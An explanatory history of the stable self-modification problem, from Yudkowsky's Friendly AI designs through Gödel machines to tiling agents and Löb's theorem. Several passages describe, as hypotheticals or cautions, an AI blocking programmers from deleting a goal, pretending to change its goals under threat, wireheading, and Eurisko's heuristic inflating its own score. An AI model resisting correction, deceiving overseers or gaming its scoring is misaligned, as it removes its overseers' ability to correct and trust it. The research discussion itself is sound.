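# The stable self-modification problem: keeping an AI's goals intact as it rewrites itself

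## The question and its first answer, 2000 to 2001

The stable self-modification problem is how an AI that can rewrite its own code could change itself many times and still pursue the goals its designers gave it. Such a system can also rewrite the part of itself that holds those goals, and each rewrite could damage them. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on this problem from its first months. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky dated the institute's creation to July 2000 in a revised edition of *The Plan to Singularity* (1999).

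Whether such an AI would want to keep its goals is a separate question from whether it could check that a particular rewrite keeps them, and from whether the goals were right to begin with.

Yudkowsky's first long answer began in September 2000 as a small side paper. It took eight months and, as he wrote in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the work it belonged to. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), set out a design for a seed AI, an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve its own code. He planned for a hard case in which the AI reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, it redesigns its own architecture without human input, and its programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. He compared this to an engineer building a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic.

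The goal system is the part of an AI that stores its goals and uses them to rate possible actions. A supergoal is a goal the AI pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only because it expects that doing so will serve a supergoal. Yudkowsky's design had one supergoal, Friendliness, his name for benefiting and not harming humans. Everything else had worth only through its predicted effect on Friendliness. In his worked example, doing A rates 23.75 and not doing A rates 8.94, so A has a net worth of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then rates 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29, and this rating falls if A's worth falls.

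### Eurisko and the sealed goal system

Yudkowsky traced the problem back to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program discovered new concepts in fields such as naval fleet design and chip layout, as well as new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search. Eurisko scored each heuristic's worth. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly rose to 999, nearly the maximum, and at first Lenat's group could not see why. They then found that whenever another rule made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

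The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard Lenat might have added, so he created a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Eurisko also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

Yudkowsky accepted that the seal worked for Eurisko and thought it would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he expected it to fail in a mature one. A seed AI that understands its own design can act on any conclusion it reaches about that design, so a component with no reason behind it looks to the AI like dead code or a bug. He gave the example of a routine that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. A young AI will believe this, but once it can examine its own beliefs,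 it will find the anomaly and remove it. If the programmers respond by locking the routine, they then have to protect the lock too, and each gain in the AI's intelligence threatens the whole arrangement.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI flag any change aimed directly at its goal system as possibly problematic, and make no such change while it is too limited to project the consequences. At first this has the same effect as Lenat's ban, but it rests on a prediction of harm, which the AI can refine as it learns to tell good changes from bad ones. All this depends on the AI being able to reach every part of its own code and on no outside force being able to restrain it. Yudkowsky adopted that as a cautious design assumption and did not try to demonstrate it.

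### A rich set of subgoals under a brittle supergoal

In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, posted to a mailing list on 28 September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) raised a different kind of worry. He imagined a seed AI in which every task, from playing chess to rewriting a routine, serves the supergoal of Friendliness through a chain of subgoals. How to do these tasks hardly ever depends on the supergoal, since the best way to play chess is much the same for a friendly mind and a hostile one. The AI would therefore learn more and more detail about its subgoals from experience, while the supergoal and its links to them stayed "crystalline and brittle". The worry was that later, superintelligent versions of the AI might favor the subgoals over Friendliness.

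Dan Fabulich replied the same day that they would, and that this was good. In *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Fabulich (2000) argued that an AI that worked out the meaning of life ought to be able to overwrite whatever goals its programmers had put at the top. For the early stages, he suggested a goal of doing what the programmers ask, even when they change their minds.

Yudkowsky eventually answered that subgoals have no independent weight in an AI's decisions. If the AI values a subgoal only for its predicted contribution to the supergoal, then no amount of chess knowledge will make it value chess for its own sake, and it will give a low rating to any action that helps a subgoal at the supergoal's expense. This resolves the problem for an AI that works this way, but it doesn't address the original worry, which was whether a system that learns most of what it knows will keep working this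 way.

Yudkowsky did concede one risk, that heuristics favouring some activity can harden into a habit that persists after the activity has stopped making sense. An intelligent AI will usually catch such a habit as it would any other mistake, but he called a habit that affects decisions about the goal system itself "a genuine scenario for catastrophic failure". He wrote that the AI should always look very far ahead when making such decisions and should always verify them deliberately and consciously.

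The talk of subgoals overrunning supergoals could also hide the danger that the supergoal itself is wrong. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), Yudkowsky reported a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering. Yudkowsky dismissed this as the familiar mistake about subgoals. But if solving the conjecture is the AI's supergoal, no subgoal has overrun it and the AI has kept its goal intact.

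### Present goals as the judge of future goals

Yudkowsky's central argument in *Creating Friendly AI* answers the question of why a self-modifying AI wouldn't just modify its goals. An AI picks actions by predicting how well their results will fulfil its supergoals, and it judges an edit to its own goal system the same way. It knows that its later self will act on whatever goals the edit leaves in place. A later self with unFriendly goals would probably bring about unFriendly events, which are bad by the AI's current goals, so the AI rejects the edit. It needs no survival instinct or special rule against tampering to do this. By the same reasoning, it will accept a change that its current goals justify.

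This protects the AI's goals only if the AI can foresee what an edit will do. If it misjudges a harmful edit, it will approve it in good faith. The AI also needs an accurate picture of itself. Yudkowsky held that a design feature lasts through repeated rewriting only if the AI's self-image includes it, because otherwise some other change will destroy it without the AI noticing. The AI must also see the feature as useful to its goals, or it will remove it. At first, its only reason to keep the feature may be the programmers' assurance that it is a good idea, with a fuller explanation to come later.

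His example of a durable feature was a fast sorting algorithm. If someone replaced it with a slow one, or even erased the AI's memory of it, the AI would sooner or later invent it again, because it would still have a reason to use it. He wanted the AI to recreate its safeguards in the same way, and wrote that "any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable."

An obvious objection is that the argument is circular, because the AI uses its goals to justify keeping them. Yudkowsky answered by separating the content of a goal from its representation, the physical record of it in memory. A man who says he cares about hamburgers because he would otherwise end up with fewer hamburgers is reasoning in a circle, since he uses the goal's content to justify itself. Someone who refuses a lobotomy because she values her intelligence is not, even though her frontal lobes take part in the decision,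 because she is protecting a part of her brain for what it does. An AI can likewise protect the code that stores Friendliness because that code leads to Friendly results.

The distinction also explains why an AI should not inflate its estimate of a subgoal's usefulness. Say the AI gives a subgoal a 90% chance of serving its parent goal. Raising the stored figure to 100% would divert time and resources from other goals to the subgoal without making it any more likely to serve its parent goal. An AI that looks far enough ahead to see this has no reason to raise the figure.

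The book gives a fairly strong answer to whether an AI of this design would want to keep its goals. Its answer to whether the AI could check a rewrite is much weaker, consisting of layers of mistake detection and the expectation that greater intelligence brings better foresight. Errors too small to foresee could still add up over many rewrites, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later made goal drift his main objection.

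### The AI that would not give up G3

Yudkowsky worked through an awkward consequence of this argument. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and treats each as correct by definition. A programmer decides that G3 was a mistake and tries to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it blocks the deletion, but only for G1 and G2 if it allows it. It judges these outcomes by its present goals, which include G3, so it blocks the programmer. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that a threat might change the result, since an AI facing destruction could find it rational to alter its goals, though it would be more rational still to pretend to.

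The reasoning that protects an AI's good goals from bad rewrites would also protect its bad goals from correction, which Yudkowsky never wanted. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), he wrote that without further design work, an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where people could see that they were stupid and wrong.

Yudkowsky also did not think that goals would stay safe by inertia. In September 2000 another poster, Matt Gingell, had compared hoping for a lastingly friendly AI to hoping that a friendly strain of bacteria would evolve into friendly people. He argued that no intermediate mind would be any better than humans are at anticipating the next, smarter one. In his reply, *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (2000), Yudkowsky agreed that changes would build up in an AI whose motives rested on inertia alone. He wanted the AI to know from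 early on that a motive can be wrong, and to be guided by something outside its current motives.

The book turned this into external reference semantics, a design in which the stored goals are uncertain hypotheses about the right goals and so remain open to correction. Yudkowsky explained it by comparing three ways in which an AI might describe its own aim:

- It aims at whatever its concept of Friendliness contains. Then it can succeed by editing the concept into something easier, a failure known as wireheading, in which the indicator of success replaces success.
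- It aims at one fixed description of Friendliness. Editing the concept no longer helps, but the AI will fight every correction, as it did over G3.
- It aims at something outside itself that its description only approximates. Editing the description does not move the target, just as changing one's idea of the sky does not change the sky's colour, and a correction from someone better informed is useful news.

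Uncertainty about what Friendliness is gives the AI a reason of its own to keep the programmers able to correct it. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. In most choices, the doubt about the description applies equally to every option and so doesn't affect the decision. It does affect the decision when an action would cut the AI off from learning more. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI that cannot tell whether Friendliness is X or Y has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it does not.

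Yudkowsky used 100,000 possible worlds to work out how far one remark from a programmer should move the AI. The AI starts out 90% confident that X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of the worlds. In 9 of those, the programmer wrongly calls X unFriendly. X is unFriendly in the other 10,000 worlds, and the programmer says so in 9,000 of them. An AI that hears "X is unFriendly" must therefore be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the programmer is right in 9,000 of them. Its confidence that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If X is G3, the AI no longer refuses to delete G3, because deleting it now looks like removing an error.

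### What counts as evidence about the right goals

This result depends on the AI's assumption that its programmer is honest and competent. If the AI thought the programmer equally likely to condemn X whether or not X was Friendly, the same remark would leave it 90% confident in X, and it would defend G3 as stubbornly as before. The AI's openness to correction therefore depends on a belief about whom to trust, which it can rewrite like any other part of its mind.

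Yudkowsky saw much of this difficulty. A system does not become uncertain about anything by raising or lowering numbers attached to its goals when certain events occur, and "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. Its supposed supergoals become proxies for whatever signal adjusts them, and the AI pursues the signal. In a dialogue in the book, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it tries to turn the universe into copies of them. A patch then makes the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system the real supergoal, and the AI offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. Fabulich's goal of doing what the programmers ask could lead to the same problem, since an AI can influence what people ask for.

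The young AI's trust in its programmers is also circular. It trusts their statements because they have told it that their statements are trustworthy, but untrustworthy programmers would have told it the same, so no further assurance from them can help. If the AI studies human nature and concludes that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate everything, its confidence in anything they affirm cannot exceed 99.8%. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, nearly everything they have taught it comes into doubt.

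Causal validity semantics was Yudkowsky's attempt at a more fundamental answer. The AI regards its goals and code as the end of a chain of causes that began with human intentions, and it looks for places where something interfered with that chain. For example, if someone means to type "friendly" and accidentally adds a q, the AI should delete the q. Yudkowsky treated a bug, a bit flipped by radiation and a badly conceived goal architecture in the same way. Under this scheme, a line of code is only evidence that a programmer once thought it worth including, and it has the same authority as that opinion typed at the console. The AI should rewrite itself as its makers ought to have written it, even if that means discarding external reference semantics or causal validity semantics itself.

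An AI needs the two designs at different stages of its growth. According to an Alignment Forum summary of the book, it needs external reference once it can resist changes to its supergoals, or can form the idea that its supergoals need protecting. It needs causal validity once it can conceive of a philosophical crisis, such as discovering that its makers were wrong about almost everything.

Following causes backwards creates its own problem, because the scheme assumes that no effect can have more validity than its causes, and the causes of any human intention, traced back far enough, are blind chemistry. Yudkowsky admitted that this rule has no ultimate foundation. He resorted to what he called renormalization, in which the goal system as a whole evaluates each of its parts and its own history, with a built-in bias against arguments that support themselves. He called himself "still slightly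 shaky" on part of this and described the conclusion as very tentative.

Together, the two designs solve the case of G3 for an AI that already has roughly the right idea of who knows about Friendliness and what counts as a mistake. Without that idea, the problem becomes how to get it right, since an AI with a distorted notion of a valid cause would use that notion to inspect itself and might find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that some correct core had to be there from the start. He hoped that a small core able to repair errors elsewhere would be easier to get right than a complete and final statement of what the AI should want. That is plausible, but the book offers no test of it.

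### Why not evolve it

Another way to improve an AI is to copy it, mutate the copies, test them and keep the best. Yudkowsky thought that undirected evolution was unsafe and saw no way to make it acceptably safe. He thought directed evolution, in which an intelligence chooses and screens the mutations, might work, but judged it substantially less safe than deliberate self-modification. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, returned to the method of mutating and testing copies.

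He reasons that when an AI modifies itself deliberately, a feature survives because the AI knows it has the feature and foresees what would damage it, whereas under mutation and testing a feature survives only if the test rewards it. In a population of AIs that reproduce according to how well they play chess, only winning counts, so blind mutation would reduce whatever supergoals they started with to the simplest one that suffices, which is to win at chess. Even an AI that began by wanting to reproduce, and played chess as a means of doing so, would end up wanting only to win. Better tests slow this loss but don't stop it, because no test covers as many situations as the real world. H59 was an earlier, small-scale example of what selection by score can favour.

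He sketched a more careful tournament, in which a Friendly AI runs the contest, protects the goal system from mutation and screens every mutant twice. One screening uses all the available computing capacity, and the other uses a tenth of it but should still catch every harmful mutation on its own. If a harmful mutation ever gets past the lighter screening, the organisers treat it as a mock catastrophe and abandon the format. The scheme relies on his guess that most mutations harmful to Friendliness would be obvious.

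Eurisko's record is mixed. When Lenat simulated evolving animals, they made almost no progress under random mutation and rapid progress once heuristics guided the changes. This is evidence that intelligent modification is faster, but little evidence that it is safer. Whenever Eurisko modified its own control code, it introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed to the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. Deliberate self-modification is the safer method only for an AI that understands itself well, and Yudkowsky accepted that an infant AI might need many near-blind mutations to make any progress. During that stage, he expected the programmers to do most of the thinking about Friendliness, and the AI to leave its goal system alone wherever it could not predict the result of a change.

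## Objections and the demand for guarantees, 2002 to 2012

Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, argued that an AI's goals could drift on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky often defended his designs. In the March 2002 post *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) granted that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will modify itself with the aim of staying Friendly, but he doubted that this aim was enough to keep it Friendly.

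Goertzel thought that the AI would almost inevitably make a small mistake in some rewrite and come out slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then aim its next rewrite at Friendliness as it now understood it, so the error would become part of the standard for checking later rewrites. *Creating Friendly AI* argues that an AI rejects edits that are bad by its present goals, but this would not prevent the problem, because the AI would see nothing wrong when judging by those goals.

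One possible fix is to give the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change much. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to do. In a system like Novamente, a concept gets its meaning from its links to a huge number of other concepts, and a substantial rewrite changes many of them. The part labelled Friendliness could look the same after the rewrite even though the AI applied it to different things. For example, an AI might keep the exact wording of a rule against harming people but come to count fewer beings as people. Goertzel accepted that a superhuman AI might discover how to hold meanings fixed, but it might do so only after its notion of Friendliness had changed.

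He suspected that continual contact with friendly humans might be the only anchor, since people who talk to each other a lot tend to keep the same definitions, though he called this "not a demonstrable panacea". Yudkowsky had given the programmers a similar role. Both ideas share a weakness, because the AI has to interpret what people tell it using concepts that may have drifted. The people's concepts could also drift towards the AI's.

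By May 2002, Goertzel was comparing goal systems to the weather. Informal arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until Lorenz's work on chaos became well known, and Goertzel thought intuitions about goal systems were probably no more reliable. He expected the real study of goal systems to begin once there were AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied on 3 May that a Friendly AI is "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself". He argued that anyone who saw only random drift in how such a mind changes would overlook the forces that make the change more than drift, and so could not build one.

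This is a fair answer to the weather comparison, because an AI, unlike a storm, may try to correct itself when it notices a fault in its goals. But Goertzel's argument from March did not depend on randomness. In his example the AI is always trying to improve itself, and each attempt looks sound by the standard it has at that moment. Yudkowsky accepted that the corrective forces would not appear automatically and that designers would have to understand and build them. In his reply, he did not explain how an AI would notice a fault in its own ability to notice faults, or how often it would fail to.

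### The arithmetic of repeated risk

The chance that an AI's goals stay intact depends heavily on how often it rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, independently of the others, and nothing repairs the damage. The chance that the goals survive n rewrites is then (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is 99.9% for a thousand rewrites, about 37% for a million, and about 0.005% for ten million. For the goals to have a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, the chance of corruption per rewrite must be no more than about one in a hundred billion.

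If each rewrite has the same chance of corrupting an AI's goals, no chance above zero is low enough for an unlimited number of rewrites. Let p₁ be the chance that the first rewrite corrupts the goals, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. The chance that the goals survive every rewrite is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. If no single rewrite is certain to corrupt the goals, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

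The error rate must therefore fall fast enough, not just approach zero. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., the chance of surviving n rewrites is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and approaches zero. If the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., their sum is finite and the chance of survival never drops below one half. Yudkowsky may well have been right to expect a more intelligent AI to have better foresight and make fewer mistakes, but the improvement would have to outpace the growing number of rewrites, and neither he nor Goertzel gave a reason to expect any particular rate.

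The result changes if corrupted goals can be repaired. If each rewrite after a corruption has a 1% chance of restoring the goals, then in the long run they are intact about 99.99% of the time, however many rewrites there are. This holds only while the AI remains able and willing to repair itself. If one corruption in a thousand also destroys that ability or willingness, the chance of permanent loss is about one in a billion per rewrite, and the chance of having avoided it after a billion rewrites is back to about 37%. Goertzel's example involves this more serious damage, since an AI with a slightly wrong idea of Friendliness would not notice that anything needed repair.

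The errors may also share a cause. Suppose the AI checks every rewrite by the same method, which has a 1% chance of being unsound and never fails if it is sound. Its total risk is then at most 1%, whether it rewrites itself once or a billion times. This is the main attraction of proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that the point was to avoid a significant "conditionally independent component" of risk at each self-modification, not to feel absolutely safe. Dependence between errors can also increase the risk, as when one misjudgement makes the next more likely.

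Goertzel returned to the problem in 2020 with a mathematical sketch. Under his goal G, an AI must achieve some good A, create an improved goal G1 in the spirit of G, and then fulfil G1. Repeating this produces a series of goals, G, G1, G2 and so on. He asked whether neighbouring goals eventually become almost identical, as the later stages in drawing a fractal snowflake do. He represented the limit as a self-referential set and proposed a way to measure each goal's distance from it. He thought convergence was plausible but did not prove it. Even if the series converges, only goals far along in it are stable. He knew of no reason why an AI that started with humanlike goals would not drift radically before reaching that point.

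### A machine that waits for a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that it should. One part of the program acts in the world, perhaps badly, while the other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. Another axiom gives the utility function, which assigns a number to how well the machine is doing. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

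The searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the search might later find, so a rewrite that passes must be worth more than waiting for an alternative. The proof must also cover everything the new program will do, including any rewrites it makes later. The rewrite may replace any of the software, even the proof searcher and the stored utility function. The machine therefore keeps its goal for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2001, but it relies on proof, whereas his AI relied on prediction.

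In theory, this stops small errors from building up, but Schmidhuber's guarantee has conditions. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the machine's proofs hold in the real world only if the axioms also describe its hardware and environment correctly. Someone must write the utility function, and the machine will pursue it whether or not it is what they meant. The machine must also pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove, and in some environments it can never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. This didn't trouble Schmidhuber, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either", but people often adopt improvements without proof.

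In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (May 2004) was similarly confident about the mathematics. He called maintaining an invariant, a fixed and well-specified property, in a self-modifying goal system "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought the hard part was designing an invariant that would not wipe out humanity. For instance, an AI built to maximise presses of a reward button might cover the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. He contrasted deductive self-improvement, which preserves an invariant with a probability of about 100%, with probabilistic methods such as directed evolution, which preserve none. He listed both as ways to destroy the human species, including deductive self-improvement when the designers do not understand the invariant they have chosen.

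### Löb's theorem enters the discussion

Five months later, Yudkowsky was much less sure that the first task was straightforward. By 19 October 2004, he had brought up Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability, in a post on SL4. By 21 October, he was calling the difficulty "a very deep AI challenge". He had argued that before a Gödel machine switches to a new proof checker, it must prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. He now asked how it could do this without running into Gödel's and Löb's results.

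Ames thought the demand for guarantees was excessive, since humans act despite some doubt. In Ames's view, an AI's designers could settle for a doubt as small as they liked and check the AI's conclusions against the world. But even a small fixed chance of error at each rewrite adds up over enough rewrites if the errors are independent. Checking against the world also exposes false predictions more reliably than altered goals, because an AI with altered goals may find that all its plans work.

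Wei Dai, another participant, answered that the machine needs a new checker only for speed, so it only has to prove that the new checker accepts exactly the same theorems as the old one. Yudkowsky objected that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If a machine's program keeps pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, doubling its speed doubles the rate of shocks. To count the faster checker as an improvement, the machine has to assume that its present reasoning works, which brings back the original difficulty.

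He sketched a repair in which the machine judges changes to its checker by a separate test, which lets the new checker accept only what the old one would have accepted. This would make some parts of the machine permanent, so Schmidhuber could no longer claim that it could rewrite all of itself. It would also rule out what Yudkowsky most wanted, an AI that could weigh rival foundations for mathematics and choose between them.

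Wei Dai replied that well-chosen axioms could make a separate test unnecessary. Yudkowsky answered on 22 October that he knew of no formal system for proving things about expected utility, let alone for proving that a shortcut would probably help. Wei Dai had also pointed out that the axioms might contain bugs, or a carelessly defined utility function, which the AI would be unable to fix. Yudkowsky called this "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell". Even if an AI uses its axioms to prove that every rewrite is correct, it can still be wrong about anything the axioms leave out.

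### Guarantees for a billion rewrites

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design, not only Yudkowsky's, will show certain tendencies unless something counteracts them, and that almost all of them will protect their utility functions to preserve their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he gave the example of an agent that loves books, which has good reason to guard against a mutation or a malicious arsonist that would make it want to burn them. Like Yudkowsky, he expected locks on an AI's code to fail, because a capable AI could build another agent to make the blocked change.

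Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An AI might have the odd goal of storing a utility function whose value is zero, which it can achieve only by changing the one it has. If storing its utility function takes substantial resources, an AI might delete parts it never expects to use. The exception he found most interesting came from Carl Shulman. An AI in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show it to its opponent as a deterrent. That AI changes its goals because doing so serves its old ones, and the argument does not guarantee that the change will be temporary.

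He also expected AIs whose goals are implicit in a complicated algorithm to write those goals out explicitly before modifying themselves. An AI could make a mistake in writing them out, and it would then carefully protect the wrong version.

The best-known illustration of goal preservation uses Gandhi. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that Gandhi would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They argued that most utility functions should be stable in the same way, provided that the AI can correctly predict the results of its self-modifications. Goertzel's objection is about that condition. Gandhi might still take a long series of pills that each seem harmless.

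In December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky called for techniques that would allow "a billion sequential self-modifications without losing the guarantee", and added that testing would not be enough. He expected an AI built without such techniques to improve itself haphazardly at first, perhaps with some drift in its values. Once it was clever enough to guarantee its own rewrites, he expected whatever values it then had to become permanently fixed. Goertzel reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

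The guarantee was meant to cover the criterion the AI uses to search for actions, not the results of those actions. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell from inspecting it that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it was looking for winning positions. They thought the same might be possible for an AI's motives, because computer chips are almost perfectly predictable. Chess is a favourable example because a few exact rules define a win. If the criterion refers to human welfare, a proof that its code has not changed does not settle Goertzel's point that the criterion's meaning depends on the rest of the mind.

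Yudkowsky still had no way to provide the guarantee. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, from August 2008, he had mentioned only in passing that the theorem "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". In 2011 he devoted much of a talk at the Singularity Summit to the problem. According to the LessWrong post *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, he asked how an AI could completely rewrite itself "without decreasing the amount of trust it had in math" with each rewrite.

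In *AI reflection problem*, a discussion on LessWrong after the talk, one commenter objected that Wei Dai's solution would let an AI copy its proof checker but not the decision rule that had allowed the copying. Another doubted that a Gödel machine in a complicated world would ever make its first rewrite, because it would have to prove that switching now was better than waiting for any later improvement. Another proposal was to leave the proof searcher fixed and let it rewrite only the part that acts, much as Lenat had sealed off part of Eurisko. The searcher would then never have to approve its own replacement, but the acting part could still accidentally destroy the searcher's hardware.

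## Proving that a successor can be trusted, 2013 to 2015

Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff gave the difficulty a precise form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their model agent has a goal, G, and a proof system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action b only after proving in T that

b → G,

meaning that if it takes action b, then G comes about. One of its possible actions is to build a successor, which may be a rewrite of itself or a separate new agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the agent to approve successors that decide by the same standard and share its goal, so that those successors could approve others in the same way. They called this tiling, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

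The agent needs a general argument that its successor's actions will achieve G, because an agent that could predict every action and prove that each one achieves G would already be as good at choosing actions as its successor. By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that the successor acts only after proving in T that its action achieves G. If whatever T proves is true, then whatever the successor does will achieve G. Anyone who trusts T will find this convincing, but the agent has to carry out the whole argument inside T, so it must prove in T that whatever T proves is true.

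### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ, which says that if T proves φ, then φ is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction, T proves φ.

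Let b′ be an action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that b′ achieves G, then b′ achieves G" only if T already proves that b′ achieves G. To make this inference for every action the successor might take, the agent would need a proof that all of them achieve G, even the ones the successor would reject. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the successor's code is identical to the agent's. Wei Dai's 2004 suggestion, to prove only that a new checker accepts the same theorems as the old one, doesn't remove the obstacle, because the agent still can't prove that those theorems are true.

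Designers cannot add the missing inference to T as an axiom. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that one instance of the axiom says that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. That amounts to saying that T is consistent, so T would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the agent could approve any successor.

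The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which cannot verify a rewrite that uses the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem with its rule that it must prove switching to a rewrite is better than continuing to search. The machine can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent. If it is, continuing to search might happen to turn up a bogus proof in favor of the best possible rewrite. The machine therefore can't prove that any particular switch is strictly better than continuing to search.

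### Weaker successors and endless chains

The simplest way around the problem is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its maker. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 consists of T0 and, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, because T3's axioms let the agent infer φ from "T2 proves φ". That successor can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0. T0 has no such axioms about any system, so the series stops after three successors.

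A designer who wants a billion rewrites could start at T1,000,000,000, so the limit doesn't by itself rule out the approach. But the designer has to fix the number in advance, and each version reasons with weaker mathematics than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to be improvements. Starting with a system that trusts every Tn only postpones the choice, because the first successor must still use some particular Tn.

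Herreshoff's "waterfall" is a chain of systems with no last member. One way to build it starts from a property that arithmetic can check for any given number but cannot prove for all numbers at once, such as "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Each system Tn consists of arithmetic and the axiom that, if n has this property, whatever Tn+1 proves is true. A calculation confirms the property for any particular n, so T0 can prove that whatever T1 proves is true, T1 can prove the same about T2, and so on.

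Every system in this chain proves the false statement that the property fails for some number, which here means that ZFC is inconsistent. In effect, each agent believes that the chain will end, though it never does. Fallenstein avoided this by limiting what each system can prove about the next. The resulting systems prove only true statements, and each can prove that the next one is correct whenever it proves a claim that something holds at every moment, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can use these systems to justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but only for goals that it can express in this form.

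Parametric polymorphism lets every version use the same system T. It adds a whole number κ whose value T leaves open and, for every statement φ about κ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent can rely on its successor's proofs if it lowers κ by one in their conclusions. Suppose the agent's goal is to avoid disaster for the next κ steps, and a successor takes over after the first step. The successor will act only on a proof that there will be no disaster for κ steps from then on. From this, the agent can infer that there will be none for κ − 1 steps. If the agent also proves that the present step is safe, that makes κ safe steps, which is what its standard requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor. Because T's theorems hold for every whole number κ, no disaster ever happens.

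This gives real tiling, with the same proof system and standard throughout, and it doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because T never proves that its own proofs are sound at the same value of κ. However, the designers must restate the goal as a countdown, which is easy when the goal is to prevent something but much harder when it is to achieve something without a deadline.

### The button that nobody presses

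An agent that trusts its successors too readily can fail in a different way. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

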